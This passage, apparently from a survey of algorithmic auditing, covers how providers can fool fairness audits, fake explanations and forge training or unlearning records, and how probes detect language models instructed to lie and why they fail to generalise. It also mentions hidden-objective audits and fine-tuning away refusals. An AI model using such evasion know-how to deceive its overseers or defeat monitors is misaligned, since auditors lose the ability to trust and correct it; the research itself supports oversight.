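This difference accounts for the whole improvement in the table. Doubling the number of cases doubles the number of answers the provider must change to close a given gap, but the share of answers changed, which the canary formula depends on, stays the same. That share doubles only because the provider closes the whole gap instead of half.

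For COMPAS and race, where the tolerance is 0.082, a better-informed provider could make far fewer changes. By the usual normal approximation, reducing the gap in the pool to about 0.065 gives the provider at least an 80 per cent chance of passing, and takes about 94 changes instead of 156. Fifty canaries would then catch it about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in the table and 68 per cent when it knows the audit set. A provider willing to accept an even chance of failing could stop at 78 changes, and its chance of being caught would also be 68 per cent.

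Hiding the audit set still helps. A provider that can't see the sample has to allow for an unlucky draw, and the commitment stops it from changing its answers once the auditor starts reading. To pass reliably, the provider must bring the pool's gap down to roughly the tolerance. The evidence supports this requirement, but not the much stronger one of closing the whole gap.

The provider also knows under this protocol that the whole pool is for an audit, so it can answer every case in the pool with a fair model and keep using an unfair one elsewhere. The auditor would then see a small gap even if the private retrieval worked perfectly, and only the canaries could reveal that the two models differ. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the provider can tailor its answers to the pool, and that a good result means little if the pool doesn't resemble the provider's real cases.

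They suggest two improvements. The auditor could ask the provider to answer the smallest group first, so that any later changes would have to come from larger groups, where each change has less effect. Or the provider could run its model on encrypted questions without seeing them, which would remove the need for a shared pool. Encrypted inference is slow, though, and often requires changes to the model.

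### Does a robust audit need data?

In the thesis, Godinot concludes that access to data is necessary for a robust audit but not sufficient. The experiments with private labels support the claim that it is not sufficient. Labels also don't stop a provider from changing its model after a one-off audit, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out.

The first half doesn't follow from the weakness of a declared hypothesis class, because an auditor can get protection in other ways. For example, an auditor who poses convincingly as an ordinary customer doesn't need to know who repaid, because the bank can't tell which applicants to lie to. Running the model on encrypted questions would have a similar effect if the auditor could verify that the bank used the same model for its customers. The thesis also suggests cryptographic certificates, although it describes them as too demanding for practical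 use so far. It also notes that a single truthful explanation of the right kind can fully determine a linear model.

Whether an auditor needs independent data depends on what counts as data. Every audit of a parity gap needs realistic applications from both groups, even when the provider is honest. If those applications count, the auditor does need data, but for reasons unrelated to manipulation. The thesis also counts user logs as data, and a definition that broad covers much of the independent evidence an auditor could have about a provider's behaviour. Labels that record the correct answers, the kind of data the experiments tested, are useful but not necessary.

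The public-prior theorem supports the conclusion that a provider can always pass if it recognises every question and the auditor compares the answers only with expectations the provider knows. To prevent this, the auditor needs secret information, questions the provider can't tell apart from ordinary use, or a way to ensure that the answers come from the model the provider really runs. Private labels provide secret information, but they give little protection if the provider can guess most of them.

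## What explanations, scores and weights add

So far the bank has answered each application with only "approve" or "refuse". It could also explain its decisions, reveal the scores behind them, or give the auditor access to the model itself. If the bank is honest, each of these steps can greatly reduce the number of queries the auditor needs. They protect less against a dishonest bank, because a bank that can falsify an answer can often falsify the extra information too.

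### One explanation of a linear rule

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how many queries explanations can save. Their auditor knows the hypothesis class and tests whether a model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing only that feature sometimes changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If 1 per cent of such pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a pair with different decisions.

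A counterfactual explanation is the most similar case that would have received the opposite decision. Suppose the bank adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands, and approves anyone whose total reaches 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 has a total of 80, so the bank refuses. The nearest applicant it would approve has an income of 44 and savings of 28, so the explanation is that the applicant needed 4,000 more in income and 8,000 more in savings.

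An auditor who knows that the rule is linear can work backwards from this:

1. The shortest route from a point to a flat boundary meets the boundary at right angles, so the changes are proportional to the weights. Changes of 4 and 8 mean that savings count twice as much as income.
2. A feature that stays the same in the explanation has a weight of zero.
3. The nearest approved case lies on the boundary, so its total is the cutoff: 44 + 2 × 28 = 100.

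In general, if the bank approves x when w·x + b is at least zero, and x′ is the nearest point on the boundary, then

x − x′ = λw, with λ = (w·x + b)/‖w‖²

Yadav and colleagues need only the direction of w to answer their question, so a single query is enough. The same query also gives the cutoff. An auditor who knows the whole rule and the mix of applicants can also calculate the parity gap. Yan and Zhang's procedure needed about 560 yes-or-no answers to estimate that gap for a linear rule with ten features.

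The proof assumes that every feature can take any value, which isn't true of group membership. Suppose the bank also deducts 1 from the total of everyone in group B, and an applicant from that group has an income of 59 and savings of 20. Their total is 98. If a switch between groups counts as a distance of 1, the nearest approved case is another member of group B whose income is 400 higher and whose savings are 800 higher. That explanation is truthful, but an auditor who applied the second step to it would wrongly conclude that the bank ignores group membership.

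Other kinds of explanation save fewer queries. An anchor is a box around a case, and the model gives all or nearly all cases in the box the same decision. At worst, the box covers only cases whose decisions the auditor could have deduced anyway. With more typical boxes, Yadav and colleagues needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model of income to the same accuracy.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation of a decision is the list of tests that led to it. The auditor keeps changing features to reach new branches until the feature in question appears in a list. On credit-default data, with a tree of 1,030 nodes, this took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. The method can give some false positives, because it counts a feature as sensitive once it appears in a list, even if both branches below that test end in the same decision.

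### Made-up reasons

All these savings depend on the explanations being truthful. Yadav and colleagues concede that if the provider takes its decisions and explanations from an entirely different model, the auditor cannot detect this. In the linear example, one false explanation would give the auditor a complete and precise description of a rule the bank doesn't use.

A provider can also report its decisions truthfully but give false reasons for them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group when it decides on loans. If the bank gave an honest counterfactual explanation, it would tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan as a member of that group. Instead, it tells them that they would have got it with twice the income.

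Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. Their attack works as follows:

1. The provider makes its decision with the discriminatory model.
2. It builds a second model that ignores the forbidden features but gives the same decision for this one person.
3. It explains the second model.

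The second model is easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes/no models that ignore the forbidden features agree with any given decision. A person who sees only their own decision and its explanation can't detect the attack, because the explanation would be accurate for a model that could exist.

Several people can detect the use of forbidden features better than one person can, by comparing their decisions. If two applicants differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions, the model must have used at least one of those features. Le Merrer and Trédan looked for such pairs in the decisions of 30 small neural networks on German credit records. They treated four features as forbidden, namely employment, age, foreign status, and a single feature combining sex and marital status, and replaced one applicant's values with another's. Changing all four features reversed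 4.25 per cent of decisions, while changing only sex and marital status reversed 0.27 per cent.

At these rates, a tester would need 107 pairs to be 99 per cent confident of finding a contradiction with all four features, and 1,704 with sex and marital status alone. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those figures correspond to 99.9 per cent confidence. A rejected applicant could not get that many pairs, but a regulator could without much effort, at least with 24 features and a model that discriminates this often.

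The explanations add nothing to this test, though, because the auditor compares decisions, as in the random-pairs test that Yadav and colleagues use as their baseline. A bank that recognises the auditor can falsify those decisions too. Checking explanations directly may take more work than doing without them. To verify a claimed counterfactual, the auditor must search for a closer case with the opposite decision. The number of queries needed to verify an anchor to within a margin Δ grows with 1/Δ², while the number needed to find a sensitive feature with random pairs grows only with 1/Δ. Yadav and colleagues recommend random pairs when the provider is likely to lie.

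A provider can also misrepresent the whole model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that looks for a short list of if-then rules to present as a summary of an unfair model. It searches for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where β and λ set how much fairness and brevity matter. On income and reoffending data, it found lists that matched the model closely but were considerably fairer.

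In the loan example, suppose the bank's model has a gap of 0.3 on 200 applicants, 100 from each group. A list that agrees with the model on 180 of them can have a gap of only 0.1, because each of the 20 disagreements can reduce the gap by 0.01. The bank could truthfully advertise the list as a 90 per cent accurate summary of its model.

Testing a summary of a model's decisions on new cases may not reveal that the summary is misleading. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such summaries also fit decisions beyond those used to build them, and that a summary made for one model can serve for another. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studied auditors or groups of users who pool the explanations they receive for single decisions and look for contradictions. When cases have many features, this can take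 an impractically large number of queries. The number depends heavily on how large a region each explanation covers, since two explanations can contradict each other only where their regions overlap.

### Scores

A bare answer changes only when a case crosses the boundary between refusal and approval. A score can move with every change to the input, so it also shows which changes help and by how much. With a linear rule and ten features, eleven exact scores reveal all the weights: one for a starting applicant and one for each feature changed on its own. (If the score is a probability, the auditor first has to convert it back into a total.)

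For more complicated models, an auditor can estimate gradients from small changes in the score, but this takes many queries. Casper and colleagues point out that several popular methods for attacking models from outside are slow ways of estimating gradients that anyone with the weights could compute directly.

### What the weights allow

Casper and colleagues give three arguments for white-box access. The first is that it allows stronger tests. With gradients, an auditor can adjust an input step by step towards one that makes the system fail, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. This works very well on images. It is harder on text because words can't change by tiny amounts, but researchers have developed ways around this, and their searches often produce gibberish that no human tester would think of trying.

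An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's internal activity directly rather than through its inputs. This makes some failures, including backdoors, easier to find, because the internal activity represents concepts more abstractly than the inputs do. An auditor who triggers a failure this way still has to check whether any real input could produce the same internal state.

Black-box testers can get some of the benefit of gradients by using another model. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, were prompts found by gradient search on a freely available model and then tried on the closed ones. But these prompts may not work on the closed model, and a failed attempt reveals little about it.

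The second part is interpretation, which means working out what a model's internal activity represents. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers when users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but white-box access lets it test whether a classifier can tell from the internal activity which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can, the model has little to base such pandering on.

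The third part is fine-tuning. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small number of new training examples can almost entirely undo this. An auditor who fine-tunes the model can find out what it can do without those refusals. The result matters most if the provider releases the weights, lets customers fine-tune the model, or might have the weights stolen. The danger is more remote for a chatbot whose weights stay secure.

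### Finding faults and ruling them out

All three techniques help an auditor find more faults, but it's much harder to use them to show that there are none. If a gradient search finds no failure, a better search might, and an ability that stays hidden after one round of fine-tuning might emerge after another. Even in the sycophancy example, the information might be present in a form the auditor's classifier can't detect.

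Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries to a black-box system can support a guarantee without further assumptions. (The Hoeffding bound assumes random sampling and honest answers, and covers only an average.) They hope that a thorough understanding of a model's internal computations could provide evidence against failures across broad classes of inputs. Such analysis is trivial for the bank's linear rule, where an auditor who reads a weight of zero for the group knows that the group never directly affects a decision. They describe it as an open challenge for large language models. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that even full access to the weights cannot always rule out hidden behaviour.

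An auditor that has the weights can run the model on its own computer, so the provider can't falsify the answers. The auditor can then measure the model's parity gap as accurately as its sample of applicants allows, but it still has to establish that the bank uses the same model for its customers.

In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan raise a broader problem with extra access. They accept that more information makes audits more efficient, but an audit that uses it depends on the provider's honesty, and every disclosure gives the provider something else to manipulate. Methods designed for one model's internals may also become useless when the provider changes the model's design. Le Merrer and Tredan want auditors to assume as little as possible about the model and to have independent ways to check what the provider discloses, such as legal powers to obtain data from its servers.

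Direct comparisons of auditors with different access are rare. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues staged an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not. Extra access can therefore help auditors find a fault that black-box testers miss. But the successful team had both weights and training data, so its success can't be credited to the weights alone. The result also doesn't show how often such a team would wrongly clear a model.

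The benefit isn't always large. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in which deception detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed detectors that didn't.

### An exchange rate for access

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each level of access is worth, and whether an auditor could make up for missing access with more data or computing power. Their procedure has seven steps:

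1. Choose what the auditor wants to find out, such as a model's parity gap.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the average error of the estimate.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that turns what the auditor sees into a verdict.
4. Define the resources and several levels of each. Here they are access to the model, the amount of data, and the size of the probe, which stands in for computing power.
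5. Train and test a probe at every combination of levels.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, and keep the best result for each combination.
7. Draw curves that connect the combinations with equal results.

The curves show how far more data can make up for less access. If a probe with little access and plenty of data does as well as one with more access and less data, an auditor can use either. The procedure is meant for researchers rather than for an actual audit, because whoever runs it needs every level of access and must know the right answers in advance.

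The first task was to estimate the parity gaps of the 1,650 small classifiers. Access to the internals made little difference. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, the answers alone gave accurate estimates, so data and computing power could replace access to the internals.

The second task, on the other 1,500 classifiers, was to catch a provider that swaps one case's answer for another's. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing yields an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe yields 1.

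These classifiers compute their output in stages, called layers, and the hidden layers are the ones between the input and the output. The table adds up the average gains from each level of access:

| What the probe sees | Approximate average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.50 |
| Also the score | 0.58 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | 0.64 |
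| Also the hidden layer nearest the input | 0.69 |

The averages include probes trained on only one query per classifier, which performed close to chance at every level of access, so an auditor with more data would do better than these averages. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, extra data added little. More data or computing power could not make up for seeing only the answers. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the case that later layers lose, which makes a substituted case easier to notice.

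How useful the scores were depended on how carefully the provider cheated. In an earlier version of the experiment, the provider replaced the real case with the most similar one that had the opposite decision. Such cases lie close to the model's decision boundary, so their scores were suspiciously near zero, and a probe with access to the scores detected the cheating almost perfectly. The researchers then made the provider choose substitutes with about the same confidence as the real case.

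They reason that many layers of internal activity are harder to fake than a single answer, which is true when a provider switches inputs. But a bank that keeps a separate, fair model for auditors wouldn't have to fake anything, because every layer would match the query and the answer. The experiment doesn't cover this form of cheating, which wouldn't produce the mismatch that the probe learned to detect.

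### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In each exchange, a user asked whether a simple statement was true. A system prompt, which the user doesn't see, instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it normally judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

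With 3,000 exchanges and the largest probe, the average AUROC was:

| Model | Reply text | Also word probabilities | Also the layer nearest the output | Also five deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The word probabilities summarise the probability the model assigned to each word of its reply, and are the language-model counterpart of the bank's score. The "layer nearest the output" is the last one the researchers sampled, 97 per cent of the way through the network. Nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model came from this one layer. A probe 25 times larger improved the result by at most 0.035 at any level of access.

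More data could make up for some of the missing access. Averaged over the four models, probes without access to any hidden layers reached 0.90 with 3,000 exchanges, while probes with access to one hidden layer reached 0.92 with only 100. The results varied a great deal between models. The probes with more data did better on Mistral (0.88 against 0.85), the two were level on Gemma at 0.93, and the probes with the hidden layer did much better on Qwen (0.98 against 0.88). An access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be quite wrong for another.

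Goyal and colleagues note that a different method might do better with the same resources, so their results are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve. Their appendix contains an example. To keep the probes small, they compressed the thousands of numbers in each hidden layer to 256. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, had an AUROC of 0.994 for Mistral when given all the numbers for the layer nearest the output, compared with 0.964 for the best probe. Mistral's apparent need for deeper layers may therefore have been mostly a result of the compression. The paper's contour plots, however, slightly overstate performance because they show the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data. For Mistral's reply text, with a smaller probe, the best run scored 0.81 and the average was 0.78.

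The larger problem for auditors is that these probes had learned to recognise one kind of lie. The researchers tried them, without retraining, on three others:

- A model denies that it knows the answer to a question from a user who has announced harmful plans.
- A model gives such a user an answer that differs from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
- A model describes its own character as the opposite of what it usually claims.

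With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberately wrong answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

More access sometimes made the probes perform worse. For Llama's wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.57 with the word probabilities and 0.49 after adding the hidden layers. More training data also slightly lowered the average result whenever the probe used hidden layers, though it helped in some cases. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie. A model that deceives without such an instruction would leave no such traces, and an auditor looking for that behaviour may have no labelled examples to train a better probe on.

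## What only training data, code and records can show

Suppose the bank trains its loan model twice, once with data from an applicant called Maria and once without it, and both runs produce exactly the same weights. If the bank had promised Maria not to use her data, only the first run broke that promise, but an auditor could not tell from any test of the weights which run produced them.

The parity gap is a property of the finished model, so it is the same for both files whatever their history. An auditor may also want to check whether the bank used Maria's data, whether training protected the applicants' privacy, whether the bank deleted records on request, and what its developers were trying to achieve. These depend on how the model was made, so the auditor needs evidence about that process, and the provider holds most of it.

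### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation. Here the computation is a training procedure A that involves some randomness, takes a database and produces a model. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

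P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) is in S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no model is more than about 1.105 times as likely with Maria's record as without it. Setting δ = 0 gives pure differential privacy. A positive δ gives the approximate version, which allows a small chance that the bound fails. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, suggest thinking of ε as about 0.1 and δ as about 10⁻⁸.

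The definition of differential privacy covers every model that training could have produced, but an auditor of a finished model sees only one. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and always releases the same file is perfectly private. Another procedure releases that file if Maria is in the database and a different one if she isn't, so its output reveals whether she is there. When Maria is in the database, both procedures release the same file, and an auditor who has only that file can't tell which one produced it.

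An auditor who can run the training procedure on databases of their choice is only slightly better off. Gilbert and McMillan calculated how many runs per database the auditor would need. In the table, which omits constant factors, n is the number of possible outputs, α is the size of the violation the audit has to catch, and β is the probability of the least likely output.

| What the auditor knows about the procedure | Pure | Approximate |
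|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No finite number is enough | At least nearly n, and at least 1/α² |
| A full description that may be false | ln(n)/(α²β²) is enough | √n/α² is enough |

To catch an excess of 10⁻⁸ in δ without a description, the auditor would need about 10¹⁶ training runs. The number of possible outputs is an even bigger obstacle, because a model with only ten 32-bit weights has about 10⁹⁶ possible versions. Gilbert and McMillan also prove that if r runs per database are enough to verify a guarantee, then r runs are enough to tell some pair of neighbouring databases apart under any procedure that clearly violates it. Differential privacy is supposed to make telling neighbouring databases apart very hard, so a guarantee that is easy to verify must be weak.

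Refuting a privacy claim is easier than establishing it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. Choose two neighbouring databases and run the procedure many times on each.
2. Build a test that guesses from each output which database produced it.
3. Measure the test's false positive and false negative rates, with margins of error.
4. Convert these rates into a lower bound on ε and compare it with the claim.

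The conversion follows from the definition. If the test answers "with Maria", the chance of that answer when she is present can be at most e^ε times the chance when she is absent, plus δ. Therefore

ε ≥ ln((1 − false negative rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose the test gives that answer for 40 per cent of the models trained with Maria and 5 per cent of those trained without her. Ignoring δ, ε must be at least ln(40/5), or about 2.1, which refutes a claim of ε = 1 if the margins of error are small enough. If both figures are 5 per cent, the bound is zero, which could mean either that the procedure is private or that the test is a bad one.

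The number of runs also limits what an audit can demonstrate. Even if a test makes no errors on 1,000 models for each database, its true error rates could be as high as 0.37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The audit therefore can't demonstrate an ε above about 5.6, however badly the procedure leaks. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that no general method can expose every false claim of pure differential privacy when the procedure is unknown.

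Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model thousands of times, so newer audits plant many examples in a single training run and try to detect their influence. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter lower bounds by adding up the signals from these examples instead of turning each into a yes-or-no guess, but this requires white-box access to the training itself. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits a finished model without retraining it, but the auditor must know from an independent source which records were in the training data and which weren't.

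All these audits produce lower bounds on ε. The guarantee is an upper bound, and it normally comes from a mathematical proof about the training algorithm, which might, for example, limit each record's influence and add a fixed amount of noise. To rely on that proof, an auditor needs the code, to check that it implements the same algorithm, and some evidence that the provider ran it.

### Deleting a person's data

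European data protection law lets people ask a company to delete their data. Deleting a record from the bank's database leaves the record's influence on the model intact. To remove that influence, the bank can retrain the model without the record, which is expensive, or adjust the weights to resemble what retraining would have produced. Both methods are called machine unlearning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither the final weights nor a full log of the training can prove that a provider has unlearned a record.

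The argument depends on how training works. A model learns from small batches of records, and each step depends only on the average of the changes that the records in the batch call for. Take a model with a single weight, which moves a tenth of the way towards the batch average at each step. If the weight starts at 0, a batch containing the values 2 and 6 moves it to 0.4, and so does a batch containing 3 and 5. If Maria's record is the 6, the bank can write 3 and 5 in its log and claim to have trained without her record. An auditor who repeats the step with the logged values will also get 0.4, even though the bank trained the model on Maria's record.

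Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a model with many weights, another batch will rarely give exactly the same update, but large batches make near matches common. If σ² is the variance of the update from one record, and a batch contains b independent records, then

chance that the batch's update is t or more from its expected value ≤ σ²/(bt²)

As the batch size b grows, all batches give nearly the same update, so almost any batch can replace any other. The researchers tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each step that had used a particular image, they drew replacement batches at random from the other images and kept the one that best matched the log. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights differed from those in the log by only about 10⁻⁶.

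They conclude that the only deletion claim an auditor can check is that the provider used a particular algorithm, designed to allow outside inspection.

Forgeability matters to Maria even if the bank could have got the same model without her record. Thudi and colleagues accept that it resembles a kind of privacy, since it gives the provider plausible deniability about any one record. But the bank could also search other people's records for a batch that reproduces the effect of Maria's record, and then train on that batch. The model would carry her influence even though her record appeared nowhere in the log. Proof that the bank trained on the listed batches wouldn't rule this out, so the auditor would also need to know how the bank chose them.

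### Checking a training log

Thudi and colleagues based their argument on an existing method called proof of learning. The provider keeps a log of the starting weights, the weights saved during training, the batches and the training settings. The auditor repeats some of the training steps and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The auditor can't require an exact match because different hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

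Proof of learning was meant to catch someone who stole a finished model and would have to invent its entire training history. A bank that falsely claims to have removed a record's influence from its model already has the real training history, so it needs to alter only the steps that used that record.

How easily a developer can forge a record of its training data depends on how large an error the auditor tolerates. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that known forging methods often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding noise. An auditor who tolerates only rounding noise would catch these forgeries. They also studied perfect forgeries, which leave no error. For some networks, infinitely many batches give the same update as the real one, but most contain impossible data, such as pixel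 values outside the permitted range. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that the set of data points that can replace a given record shrinks rapidly as the tolerance falls. This is compatible with Thudi and colleagues' theorem, which holds the tolerance fixed and increases the batch size. Dixit and colleagues infer that forged records would be unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. That seems optimistic, because a forger can search for suitable data instead of drawing it by chance, and Thudi and colleagues built their forgeries from genuine images in the same dataset.

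Spot checks can also miss the steps that used a particular record. Suppose training took 10,000 steps and Maria's record appeared in ten of them. An auditor who repeats 100 random steps has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of those ten. The auditor would have to repeat the entire training to be certain of including them all.

The starting weights must also be random for a log to identify the training data. Otherwise the bank could train on Maria's data first and present the result as its starting point. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the provider commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They use the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that convinces an auditor of which data produced a model.

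Their other check relies on a model fitting data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the log lists a batch that the model was never trained on, the next saved weights should not show this effect. These checks caught all the attacks on proof of learning known at the time. However, the provider must still keep its intermediate weights and show the auditor its data, and the effect of a single record in a large batch may be too small to detect. Cryptographic proofs could keep the data secret, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes such a system with defences against two known forging methods.

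### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Much recent work on deletion involves testing the model instead of the log. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that an auditor generally can't check whether a model behaves as if the provider had retrained it without the deleted data, because there is no retrained model to compare it with. It proposes a statistical condition on the model's outputs instead.

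Outputs are weak evidence because the provider controls them. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed that a provider can nearly always pass output-based tests of unlearning with a model whose internal representations of the data haven't changed. The paper's method, which compares the internal activity of the original and supposedly unlearned models, detected almost all of these fakes, but it assumes that the provider submits its real models. The main experiments deleted a whole category of images or a tenth of the training examples, which should leave a much clearer trace than deleting one person's record.

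With language models, the evidence of deletion can be even further from what the person asked for. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) judged eleven unlearning methods by whether the model forgot the data, whether it kept its other abilities, whether outsiders could tell what had been deleted, and whether the provider could produce evidence of the deletion. That evidence is a score comparing how likely the original and unlearned models are to produce the deleted text. No method met all four criteria.

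Tiwary and colleagues improve weak scores by training the unlearned model directly on them, until word fragments of the deleted text are on average about 400 times less likely than before. But the original model still generates draft answers, and a filter rejects those that contain deleted material. Users may never see Maria's data again, but the provider still runs a model trained on it. The provider also computes the evidence itself.

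*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests the algorithm, as Thudi and colleagues recommend. Some unlearning algorithms come with a guarantee much like differential privacy, in which a small ε means the result is hard to distinguish from a retrained model. In each run of the audit, a random half of a set of candidate batches is added to the training data and then deleted by the algorithm, while the other half is never used. The auditor tries to tell from the final model which batches were deleted. The more often the auditor is right, the larger the lower bound on ε.

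One algorithm's proof applied only to convex models, a simple kind whose training can't get stuck in a false optimum. On an image classifier, which isn't convex, the audit found that the algorithm's ε was at least 142.5, so the guarantee was worthless there. For another algorithm, whose proof did apply, the audit's lower bound on ε stayed near zero even when the claimed ε was 100,000. An ε that large guarantees practically nothing, so the algorithm may delete data much better than its proof guarantees, or the audit may be too weak to detect the failure.

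This audit can therefore refute a guarantee but not confirm one. The auditor also has to know the initial weights and the order of the data, and run training and deletion at least 60 times for each result. Even then, the audit tests the algorithm, which the provider may not have used when Maria made her request.

### What data and code add to other audits

Fairness and safety are mostly properties of the finished system, so an auditor can test for them directly. For these properties, information about how the system was built helps the auditor decide what to test and work out why something went wrong.

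Training data can reveal the source of an error. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, which earlier users had overlooked. If an auditor learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training came from an unrepresentative group, the auditor knows which social biases to look for. The auditor can also check whether the training data included the questions in a test, in which case the model's score is weak evidence of its ability.

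The training objective shows what the developers designed the system to optimize. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes around 2017. Company researchers later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the objective earlier could have asked the company to justify the weighting and tested its effects.

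Source code also includes the rules applied outside the model. Suppose the bank automatically refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, and members of group B move house more often. An auditor with only the weights would find a small parity gap in the model and miss the rule. Querying the whole system would reveal the larger gap but not its cause. With the code, the auditor can see the rule and test applicants just below and just above two years.

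Code and documentation save time as well. Fine-tuning a large model usually depends on settings that the developer has spent weeks or months selecting, and an auditor who gets them doesn't have to repeat that work. The results of internal tests let the auditor concentrate on what the developer didn't examine.

### Genuine records, misleading sample

Data from the provider can mislead even if every record is genuine. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2020) considered a provider that publishes part of its records as evidence of fairness. Their algorithm picks a subset that meets a chosen fairness target and otherwise stays as close as possible to the full data, so an auditor using statistical tests would have difficulty telling it from a random sample.

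Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 decisions, divided equally between the two groups and between lower and higher incomes. It gives the auditor 200 of them, 50 from each combination of group and income:

| Applicants | Approved in the full records | Approved in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, lower income | 50% | 40% |
| Group A, higher income | 90% | 80% |
| Group B, lower income | 20% | 30% |
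| Group B, higher income | 60% | 70% |
| Parity gap | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The sample has the same mix of groups and incomes as the bank's real customers, so comparing them on these features would find nothing wrong. Some independent information about the decisions might not help either. If the auditor asked 100 random applicants from group B and 40 had been approved, the difference from the sample's 50 per cent could easily be due to chance.

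The simplest remedy is for the auditor to draw the sample. The bank could commit to a numbered list of all its decisions before the auditor picks numbers at random. The bank could still omit some decisions, so the auditor would also need to find applicants through other sources and check that the list includes them, with the decisions they actually received.

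## Tying the audit to the model that users get

An audit protects the bank's customers only if the bank uses the audited model to decide on their applications. An auditor can look for evidence of this from outside by comparing the answers different people get at different times. The bank can also prove which model produced an answer.

### A second view of the service

Many platforms give regulators an API, an interface through which a program can request data, while ordinary users see a website or an app. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) examines what an auditor gains by comparing the API's answers with the data that users see. The auditor collects the user-facing data by scraping, which means using a program that visits pages as a user would. The paper assumes that the platform may falsify the API's answers but not the scraped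 data.

To compare the two sources, the auditor needs a rule that connects them, which the researchers call a proxy. The rule says how probable the API's answers are, given the scraped data. The auditor sets a threshold ζ and treats the sources as consistent if

P(API answers | scraped data) ≥ ζ

The auditor can detect any false API answer if the proxy is perfect, because only one set of answers then fits the scraped data. With a poor proxy, every set of answers fits, so the platform can always find one that passes the audit. Most real cases are between these extremes.

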